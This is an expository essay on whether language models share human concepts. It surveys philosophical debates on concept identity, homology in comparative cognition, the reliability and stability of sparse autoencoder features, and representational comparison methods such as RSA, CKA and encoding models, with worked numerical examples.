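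They also imagined two people who agree exactly about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also has an axis for animacy, and thinks that rocks are much more animate than turtles. The three shared axes match perfectly, but it would be odd to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock. Laakso and Cottrell's measure could detect this difference, but only if the test items included animals, because a person who thinks rocks are animate should place them nearer to animals.

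In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) defended part of Churchland's program. He thought Fodor and Lepore still treated each unit as if it stood for a property. On his account, clusters of nearby activations carry the content, and networks with different numbers of units can form the same clusters. What a cluster stands for depends on which properties of the samples matter to the network's output. Distances between activations therefore help researchers find the states that carry content, but relations to the world determine that content.

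Shea treats a match in distances as strong evidence of shared content only when two networks have learned to give the same outputs for the same samples. A person and a language model do not meet that condition. A poor match does not show that content differs, because two networks could form clusters with the same content but arrange them differently. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón had raised this possibility as an objection to the method. Because the method compares whole arrangements, it also cannot show which particular concepts two systems share.

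Churchland's appeal to causes also brings back the first view of concepts. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if causal relations to red things are enough to give a redness axis its content, causal relations to dogs are not enough to give the concept of a dog its content. If they are enough, a concept's position in the space is not needed to fix its content. Laakso and Cottrell relied on such causal relations in practice, since they knew which points stood for red because they had shown the network the red samples.

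### How much sameness to ask for

Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity between concepts can replace identity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that applies "dead" to both is mistaken. Dogs resemble cats, but it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats. These examples show that a bare claim of similarity is not very informative, but not that people need identical concepts to understand each other.

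Suppose one person thinks that philosophers should be well read but engineers need not be, and another thinks the reverse. Fodor and Lepore ask how different these two people's concepts of an engineer are, and doubt that there is a principled answer. Most people would say that the two disagree about engineers, which requires them to have roughly the same thing in mind.

Exact identity is too strict a standard for comparing a person's concept with a model's, since two people would fail it too. The variation between people is a more useful standard. Researchers can state which respect they are comparing, such as what the concept applies to or which conclusions follow from it, and measure how much people differ in that respect. They can then check whether the model falls within that range, although this does not settle what a concept is.

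### Classifying capacities as biologists classify organs

These standards mostly compare two minds as they are now. In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky argued for treating psychological categories as homologies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes his view of homology as having two parts. A shared developmental module constrains how each animal builds the trait, and common descent explains why different species have that module.

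Classifying by descent and classifying by function can give different results. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, so they do not go back for worms that will have rotted. Cuttlefish seem to keep track of their meals in a similar way. The two lineages separated over 550 million years ago, so this kind of memory may have evolved twice. It would count as one capacity if classified by function, but on Ereshefsky's approach separate origins would make it two.

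Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, uses biology to argue that the human version of a capacity shouldn't be the standard for all the others. She distinguishes a character, a trait that can persist across species, from the form it takes in one species. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine tooth are forms of the same character, although they look nothing alike. Psychologists treat the human form as the standard when they describe an animal's memory as not quite "full-fledged" because it differs from a person's, though nobody calls other animals' skulls incomplete because they differ from a cat's.

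Researchers who define syntax by the nested structure of human sentences rule out syntax in birds from the start. Figdor prefers a proposal by Sergio Balari and Guillermo Lorenzo, who define syntax by a simpler operation that combines units into larger ones. Birds and people might both have this operation, and people might build more complex structures with it because they have more working memory. Under this definition, researchers would need evidence to determine whether only humans have syntax.

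Figdor's approach requires a way to tell when two species have the same character, or trait. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, suggest looking at how a cognitive capacity develops. They borrow the idea of a character identity mechanism, a developmental mechanism that evolution has conserved and without which the trait does not form. Many causes lead into this mechanism, and many effects lead out of it. On their view, two species have the same cognitive capacity if the same character identity mechanism produces it in both.

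Krickel and Goddu also use birdsong and human syntax as their test case. Young songbirds must hear adults sing, just as infants must hear speech. Infants practice by babbling, and young birds by producing rough early song, before they master the skill. Some neurons that songbirds need for learning resemble cell types in the mammalian cortex. Krickel and Goddu do not think these similarities are enough to decide the case. Researchers would first have to identify every component that each species needs to acquire the skill, and then find out whether the mechanisms share a structure.

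Neither account can be extended directly to a language model. Figdor notes that artificial systems need not evolve, and Krickel and Goddu's mechanisms have to persist across biological lineages. Their emphasis on learning is still useful because it draws attention to how a system acquires a concept. A child learns about fear partly by being afraid, unlike a model trained only on text. De Beer found that homologous organs can develop in different ways, which is a reason not to treat this difference as decisive.

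### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, regardless of its origin. That role consists of the inputs that cause the state, its interactions with other states, and the behavior that results. Similarly, a chess piece is a pawn because of how it moves in the game, whether it is wood or plastic. A brain or a computer could therefore have the concept of fear if some state in it played the right role. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) express a similar idea as the "cognition thesis", that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts have the right arrangement.

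In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a living person. This "Swampman" would talk about fear and run from bears just as the original would, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. A functionalist would say it has the concept of fear.

Shea argues that the circumstances in which a representation developed help determine its content, contrary to the claim that history never matters. He also argues that this fits people's reasons for attributing content. One such reason may be to explain mistakes. If a network learned to use a state for blue samples, that history is a basis for saying that it makes an error when a purple sample produces the state. A trained network has this kind of history because it comes from individual learning, although the network has no history of descent.

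Figdor objects that functional roles are too loosely defined. If pain is partly defined by wincing, someone must decide what counts as wincing in a mollusc or a computer, and people who disagree about whether it is in pain usually disagree about that too. She thinks biologists can avoid the problem by tying roles to evolved traits. Researchers who study artificial systems cannot do this, so they have to say in advance which inputs, inferences and behavior they will count as part of a role.

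The functionalist is right that common descent doesn't determine whether two concepts have the same content. An inherited structure can take on a new function, as the reptilian jaw bones did in the mammalian ear. Likewise, a feature that a model learned from human writing might come to stand for something else, and one that arose independently could stand for the same thing as a human concept. Origin is still useful evidence because it can help predict whether a similarity will hold in untested cases.

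### Mechanisms that differ from the human one

Even functionalists have to decide how much detail to include in a concept's functional role. If the role includes every step in the human brain's processing, only something very like a human brain will qualify. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a model's competence merely because it uses a different process from people.

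They use addition as an example. A model that looks up its answers in a huge table of memorised sums cannot add, because it fails on any sum not in the table, but a model that has learned a general procedure can, even if no human adds that way. They judge a procedure by how general and flexible it is. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for, not a condition every system must meet.

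Millière and Rathkopf's argument is about whether a model has a real competence, not whether it has the human one. A model that adds in an unfamiliar but general way might share the content of the human concept of addition without sharing its mechanism. Their argument is a good reason not to infer a difference in content from a difference in mechanism, but it gives no reason to assume that the content is the same.

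They also describe a bias in how researchers interpret failure. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Voudouris and colleagues recount the same problem in animal research. Dogs seemed unable to track a hidden reward when experimenters moved it inside a container, until later work showed that the container was distracting them. A model that fails a test of a concept may likewise be failing at some other part of the task.

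The opposite mistake is to see human concepts where there are none. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a risk when researchers decode a feature that the network barely uses.

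## Evidence from what activates a feature

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. For example, they label a feature "dog" if those inputs are all pictures of dogs. This is the most common evidence that a feature matches a human concept, but it is easy to overinterpret.

### How features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far more than people can inspect, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Another language model then reads each label and predicts which new texts will activate the feature, and the label scores high if the predictions are right. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that language models both write and grade the labels, with no correct answers to check them against. Several models may also agree on a wrong label because they share a bias.

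Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps people find these errors and separates faults in the label from faults in the feature. A label may leave out a shared spelling pattern, such as a common word ending, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone. A better label would fix this. No label will help if the feature activates on unrelated texts, or if two features divide a concept arbitrarily. For example, each might respond to a random-looking selection of mathematical terms.

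### Fifty dogs out of fifty

Suppose a researcher runs an image network on 10,000 pictures, 500 of which show a dog, and one feature responds like this:

| Pictures | Number | Activation on each | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, strong response | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Dogs, weak response | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Dogs, no response | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, weak response | 1,100 | 2 | 2,200 |
| No dog, no response | 8,400 | 0 | 0 |

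The researcher looks at the top fifty examples, sees fifty dogs and labels the feature "dog". But dogs account for only 27 percent of the feature's activity (800 of 3,000 units). Only 200 of the 1,300 pictures that activate the feature show a dog, and 300 of the 500 dog pictures do not activate it. The researcher cannot learn this from the top fifty examples, because they leave out both the weak responses and the dogs that produce no response.

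Real neurons can behave in a similar way. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how the network's performance changed on each of the 50,000 pictures in a standard test set. One earlier labeling method had used only the fifteen pictures that activate a neuron most. On average, those fifteen accounted for 0.26 percent of the neuron's total effect, although each mattered about nine times as much as an average picture. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so anyone who looked only at the top examples would have missed the dogs.

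Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce features with a single meaning, and most of the features researchers have tested respond reliably. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model fifteen texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, since people judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples.

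That makes about 6 percent of well-labeled features unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four-fifths of their sample, including features that rarely activate. They also found that features were less reliable in larger autoencoders. Someone who wants to use a feature labeled "harmful requests" to detect such requests needs to know whether that feature is unreliable, and its top examples will not show this.

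A label can also be too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine testing a neuron that responds to pets on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds to the first three. If people check only those three pictures, "animal" fits as well as "pet". A better score divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" then scores 3/3, "dog" 2/3 and "animal" 3/6. In the example with 10,000 pictures, "dog" would score only 200/1,600, or 12.5 percent.

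Oikarinen and colleagues tested eighteen such scores by deliberately making the labels too narrow or too broad. Only five, including this one, reliably dropped in response. Some of the most widely used methods failed the test, such as checking only the top examples.

Even an accurate label may not identify a particular feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labeled in two language models, and found only 235 different labels. The experts had used "plural nouns" for 101 features across 18 layers. According to their notes, some of these features respond in algebra, others in scientific writing, and others in several languages. This much repetition may be unusual, since many of the features came from the same area of grammar. Still, if a network has 101 features for plural nouns, it is unclear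 which of them, if any, is the counterpart of a person's concept of a plural. Steering can help distinguish such features, because features with the same label may affect the model's output differently.

### Concept cells and the neurons of CLIP

Neuroscientists also work out what a neuron stands for by finding what activates it. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. One patient had a neuron in the hippocampus that responded to photographs and a drawing of the actor Halle Berry, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name. These have little in common visually, so the neuron seemed to respond to the person rather than to a particular visual pattern. Neurons like this became known as concept cells.

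In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar neurons in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. One responded to photographs and cartoons of Donald Trump and to his written name. The researchers themselves compared these neurons to concept cells, and the two kinds are strikingly similar in what activates them.

The researchers then stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP had classified the bare apple correctly, but it now classified the picture as an iPod with over 99 percent confidence. A person who reads the label still sees an apple with a piece of paper on it. Similarly, Halle Berry's name may make someone think of her, but they do not mistake the name for the actor. CLIP, however, could treat a written word as the thing it names. This difference would not show up in a list of inputs that activate a neuron, because the lists for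 CLIP and the patient both include photographs and names.

This experiment tested CLIP's overall classification, so it does not show that any single neuron caused the mistake. The labels on concept cells also need caution, because experimenters can show a patient only about a hundred pictures in a session. A neuron that had responded to Jennifer Aniston later turned out to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The CLIP neuron that responded to Trump also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence. A concept cell is at most one part of what a person uses to think about someone, so a match between a concept cell and a model's neuron would not by itself mean that the person and the model share a concept.

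### Asking people and a network the same question

A fairer comparison would use the same task and method of analysis for people and networks. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) did this with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. Whether two objects go together depends on the third. A dog and a cat go together when the third object is a hammer, but perhaps not when it is a wolf.

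The researchers used 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures, covering 1,854 objects. They compared these with choices from VGG-16, an older image network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The network could not pick an odd one out directly, so they computed its choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer. For each pair of pictures, they multiplied the matching activations and added up the results. They counted the pair with the highest total as the most similar and the third picture as the odd one out.

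With only two activations, a dog might be (3, 1), a wolf (2, 1) and a chair (0, 2). Multiplying the matching activations and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for the dog and wolf, but only 2 for the chair with either animal, so the chair is the odd one out. The researchers did this for 20 million sets of three, drawn from 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

They then looked for a short list of properties, or dimensions, that would explain the choices. An algorithm scored every object on each dimension and adjusted the scores until they predicted which object was the odd one out. No score could be negative, and the algorithm pushed most of them to zero, so that a few dimensions described each object. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human dimensions accounted for 91 percent of the variation that any model could have explained, given how noisy the choices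 were.

Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name. Twelve people looked at the pictures that scored highest on each one and suggested labels such as "food-related", "green" and "round". Two experts then sorted the human and network dimensions without knowing which were which. They judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or what it is for. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". The researchers found the same tendency in four other networks, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

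Mahner and colleagues also tested the labels by mapping which parts of a picture raised its score on a dimension, generating pictures that would score as high as possible, and altering the color, shape or background of existing ones. The results mostly supported the labels. By the usual standards of interpretability, the network had an animal dimension much like the one people have.

Direct comparison, however, revealed differences between the human and network dimensions. The researchers paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it best across the objects. The closest pairs reached a correlation of 0.80, and the others were progressively lower. They then looked for pictures that scored high on one member of a pair and low on the other. On the animal dimension, some pictures of animals scored high for people but very low for the network, while cages and wire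 mesh scored high for the network. The network's version of a dimension for stringy things also included objects that were not like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

A photograph of a cage often has an animal in it, so learning to separate the two may do little to help a network classify photographs. The top examples and the generated pictures missed the difference because they showed only what raised the network's score. The informative cases were those where the network and people disagreed, and researchers could find them only because they had human scores for the same objects. To test whether a "fear" feature matches the human concept, researchers could likewise collect texts that people consider fearful but that don't activate the feature, and texts that activate it but that people don't consider fearful.

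People and the network also often picked the same odd one out for different reasons. The researchers removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones for the network.

The study compares people's considered judgments with the activations of a network that learned only to classify pictures. People may use more of their knowledge to judge which objects are alike than to recognise an object, and Mahner and colleagues leave open whether human vision has a similar visual bias during recognition. We also can't infer from VGG-16 how large the gap would be in a current language model.

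### Whether the feature is a stable unit

All these comparisons depend on there being a definite feature to compare. But training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers might produce different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles, so this threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two random directions would rarely meet it, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle.

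Two runs on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two runs on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in a run appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One was for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest partner in another run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

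Features also change with the size of the autoencoder. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a small autoencoder may have a single feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Features can also merge, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each color and each shape, and need two to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and describe the blue square with one. Because training penalizes active features, the larger autoencoder tends to learn the nine combinations, even though they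 contain no new information. To look for such mergers in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

This makes it hard to say which concepts a network has. People can easily switch between thinking of a mark as a comma and as punctuation, but whether a researcher finds a counterpart to "punctuation" in the network may depend on the size of the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task, which is sensible for engineering but leaves open which features belong to the model itself.

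Others have replied that the instability is less serious than it looks. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urged researchers to measure consistency routinely and reported a consistency of 0.80 on a language model. This figure is the average similarity of paired features, not the percentage of features shared, so it cannot be compared directly with the 30 percent for Llama. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and argued that this design should recover the same features every time if certain mathematical conditions hold. In a small artificial test with known features, TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 for recovering them, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. On real models, however, Paulo and Belrose had found TopK autoencoders less stable than the standard design.

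The largest study so far supports Paulo and Belrose on that point but gives a more reassuring interpretation of the instability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 52 percent of the features in a run reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in almost none. In a standard autoencoder, 81 percent of features were that stable, but it rebuilt the model's activations less accurately.

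The unstable features activated rarely and often responded to a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features made the model worse at predicting text than removing unstable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

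The unstable features were more than noise, because together they filled much the same region of the activation space in each run, even though their individual directions differed. Similarly, two people can draw grids at different angles over the same map, and both grids will cover the same ground even though their lines don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial system, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. Where it does, a researcher should compare the human concept with the whole region, because the single direction is partly an accident of training.

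They also ran the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any features were stable, yet many still received high-scoring labels. So a plausible label alone does not show that the model has learned a concept, but checking whether the feature reappears can catch some misleading labels.

How many features reappear depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three runs on a small language model. About 64 percent of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 features for each input, 56 percent when it used 128, and only 3 percent when it used 256. Most features in the last run hardly ever activated, but even among the active ones, only about 16 percent were stable.

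Lim and colleagues also found that they could predict from a single run which features would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its neighbors. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, perhaps because crowded regions hold information that every run must capture. Researchers could use this method to screen features without training dozens of autoencoders.

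### What a search for human concepts can miss

The "afraid" vector in Claude is an average, so it avoids the problem of random starts. But averages and probes both require researchers to choose a concept first. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this biases the whole field. Researchers mostly look for concepts they already have, such as refusal, truth or sentiment, so most of what they find is familiar. Even with sparse autoencoders, researchers usually judge the results by whether people can name them.

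Pierucci and colleagues propose that a model may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. In a hypothetical example, a feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might label the feature "violated expectation", even though the model is using a more exact distinction.

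Part of their case is a mathematical proof. They count any set of a network's possible internal states as a property, so a network with three states has 2³ = 8 properties, and one with N states has 2ᴺ. People describe properties with finite strings of symbols, and an endless numbered list could include every such string. But if a network had infinitely many possible states, no numbered list could include every set of them, as the mathematician Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century, so some properties would have no description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision and have finitely many states, so every property has a description in principle, but most descriptions would be far too long to use.

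The proof is sound, but it shows very little about trained models. Pierucci and colleagues accept that nearly all of these sets are arbitrary collections of states that a network never uses. The same reasoning would apply to a brain or to the weather. The proof shows that properties nobody can describe are possible, but not whether training ever produces a representation of one. Pierucci and colleagues still expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mainly from what people have written.

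They have not tested whether xeno-representations exist, but they outline how researchers might look for one: find a structure that appears reliably across many contexts, show that changing it changes the model's behavior, and then see whether every attempt to label it fails. The last step would be the hardest to interpret, because labels also fail when the labeling model misses a pattern, when the autoencoder splits a concept arbitrarily, or when a human concept is hard to put into a few words.

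The argument about bias is more persuasive than the proof and does not depend on it. If researchers search a network for 171 emotions and find a direction for each, they learn little about how much of the network is organized in human terms, because they looked only for human concepts. But this bias is no reason to doubt a particular match that has survived a search for counterexamples.

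## Comparing the geometry of two systems

Researchers can compare how two whole systems arrange the same set of things, rather than examining one feature at a time. For example, they can check whether both systems place dogs near cats and far from trucks. They call this arrangement the geometry of a system's representations.

### No dimensions in common

A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records changes in blood oxygen in each one, an indirect sign of how active the neurons there are. When a person looks at a picture of a dog, a scan of one brain region might produce 500 numbers, while a network that processes the same picture might produce 4,096 activations. Khaous and Wisniewski explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) that these two sets of numbers can't be correlated directly, because nothing pairs voxel 12 with unit 12 or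 with any other unit.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem as Laakso and Cottrell did with small networks. Researchers present the same items to both systems and correlate the distances between items, not the responses themselves:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(distances between items in X, distances between the same items in Y)

Here ρ is usually a rank correlation. It is 1 if both systems put the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. N items form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a study of 100 items compares 4,950 distances.

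The method works even when the measurements have different units. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early application, in which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared fMRI scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Both species had looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects.

### Four items in two systems

Suppose a scan covers two voxels and a network has three units. Each number below is a response minus that voxel's or unit's average across the four items.

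| Item | Brain (2 voxels) | Network (3 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (−2, 2) | (−3, 2, 1) |
| Cat | (−1, 2) | (−2, 0, 1) |
| Car | (2, −1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Truck | (1, −3) | (3, −1, −1) |

In the brain, dog and car differ by 4 on the first voxel and 3 on the second, so they are √(16 + 9) = 5 apart. In the network they differ by 5, 3 and 2, so they are √(25 + 9 + 4), or about 6.2, apart. The other distances follow the same way, and the ranks run from the closest pair to the furthest.

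| Pair | Distance in brain | Rank | Distance in network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 1.0 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Car–truck | 2.2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Cat–car | 4.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Dog–car | 5.0 | 4 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Cat–truck | 5.4 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Dog–truck | 5.8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6 |

The ranks differ by one for four of the six pairs and agree for the other two. The rank correlation over n pairs is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Both systems place animals far from vehicles, but they differ on finer points, such as whether dog and cat are closer together than car and truck.

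### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two items is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. In the brain, dog and cat have an inner product of (−2 × −1) + (2 × 2) = 6, and dog and truck have −8. The numbers are already centered (each voxel and unit averages zero), so a positive inner product means that two items differ from the average in similar directions, and a negative one means that they differ in opposite directions.

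If K is the table of inner products in one system and L is the table in the other, then

linear CKA = (sum of K × L) / √((sum of K²) × (sum of L²))

where each sum runs over every cell of the tables, including each item paired with itself. For the four items this is 879 / √(666 × 1,202) = 0.98. Identical arrangements score 1.

Simon Kornblith and colleagues brought CKA into machine learning in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that CKA identified corresponding layers in networks that differed only in their random starting values, while several other common measures did not. CKA and RSA have different formulas, but Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that they become equivalent once RSA includes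 a centering step.

### Encoding models

A third method, the encoding model, uses one system to predict the other. Researchers look for a weight for each of the network's units so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to a voxel's reading:

predicted voxel = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + w₃ × unit 3

Researchers predict the readings for each voxel separately, then correlate the predictions with the real readings. They often call the result a brain score. This is now the most common approach. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies of language models and found that 22 used it.

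In the four-item example, the weights −1, −1 and −3 reproduce the first voxel's readings exactly. For the dog, the predicted reading is 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. This perfect fit is uninformative because three weights can fit any centered readings for these four items. Researchers therefore fit the weights on some items and test the predictions on others.

Prediction can also work in one direction but not the other. The three units reproduce both voxels exactly, but no weighting of the two voxels reproduces the second unit. A network can therefore fully predict a brain region and still contain much that the region lacks.

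### What each measure ignores

Each of these measures is unaffected by some changes to a representation. Rotating the arrangement changes each unit's activations but leaves the distances and inner products the same, just as turning a map doesn't move the cities closer together. Doubling every activation doubles all the distances but keeps their order the same. Stretching the arrangement in one direction changes some distances more than others. For example, if the network's second unit became ten times as active, the dog would move far from the cat.

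| Change to the network | RSA | Linear CKA | Encoding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.98 | exact fit |
| Rotate the arrangement | 0.89 | 0.98 | exact fit |
| Double every activation | 0.89 | 0.98 | exact fit |
| Multiply unit 2 by ten | 0.54 | 0.75 | exact fit |

The encoding model compensates for the stretch by making the second weight ten times smaller. In general, it is unaffected by any linear change that can be undone, whereas CKA, and RSA with straight-line distances, are unaffected only by rotation (including mirror images) and uniform rescaling. In practice, most researchers penalize large weights when fitting an encoding model, so stretching does have some effect.

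Kornblith and colleagues thought that ignoring every linear change was too permissive. Khaous and Wisniewski explain that doing so discards the difference between directions in which activations vary a lot and those in which they hardly vary, which makes trained and untrained networks look alike. The choice also matters for concepts. Suppose a network stores whether something is alive only as a tiny variation in its activations. An encoding model could use that information, while RSA would show that it barely affects which things the network places close together.

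### One story in three languages

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). They divided the text into 1,649 sentences matched across the languages and ran it through three copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, each trained on only one of the languages.

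The researchers first compared the models with one another. They used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best aligned one model's activations with another's, then measured the correlation on the other half. On average, the correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and the gap grew from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. These correlations are weak, but each model had learned only to predict words in its own language.

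Next, they fitted an encoding model for each listener on eight of the story's nine parts and used it to predict brain activity during the ninth. They compared the activity predicted for an English listener with the actual activity of French and Chinese listeners at the same sentences, and did the same for the other languages. The predictions worked across languages in most regions where they had worked within one. Maps of accuracy across the brain for the two kinds of test correlated at 0.974, so prediction succeeded in almost the same places. Accuracy was slightly lower across languages, most clearly in regions that process speech sounds.

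Similar sounds or spelling cannot explain much of this result, since English and Chinese share little of either. The result probably depends on the meaning of the sentences, or on something else that a faithful translation preserves. But the researchers used a single children's book in professional translations, which may have made the languages look more alike than they are. They also gave a multilingual version of BERT the story in 58 languages. The closer a language's activations were to those for English, the better they predicted the English listeners' brain activity (a correlation of 0.87), so the shared geometry still reflects some features of particular languages.

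### Scenes described in words

The match also extends from language to vision. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They gave the language model MPNet only the captions that other people had written for the photographs. Although MPNet had learned from text alone, its activations matched activity across the higher visual areas, both by RSA and with an encoding model. The encoding model's accuracy came close to the agreement between one participant and the average of the others.

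Doerig and colleagues then tested which information produced the match. Full captions worked better than lists of the objects in each picture or averages of the activations for individual words. Word order contributed little, since scrambled captions produced activations that correlated at 0.91 with those for the originals. The match therefore seems to depend on how the things in a scene go together, not on grammar or on the objects alone.

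The encoding model also worked for sentences the researchers made up. In brain areas already known to respond to people, it predicted more activity for sentences like "Man with a beard smiling at the camera" than for descriptions of landscapes.

### Object concepts in multimodal models

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, which makes the comparison with people fairer. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave a multimodal model, Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and a text model, ChatGPT-3.5, the odd-one-out task that Mahner and colleagues had used with an image network. Gemini received pictures of the objects, and ChatGPT received short descriptions. Each model judged the same sets of three objects as people had, and the researchers summarized its choices with 66 dimensions.

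Forty-two of Gemini's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. People also relied on colors such as red and black, but neither model had separate dimensions for these colors.

These dimensions come from the models' answers, because the companies do not give outsiders access to the activations. To test whether using answers instead of activations makes a difference, Du and colleagues examined two models whose activations they could read. For the multimodal model Qwen2-VL, similarities based on its choices correlated at only 0.38 with similarities based on its activations. The choices were closer to human judgments (0.70, against 0.42 for the activations). A model can therefore judge similarity much as people do even when the distances between its activations match human judgments less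 closely.

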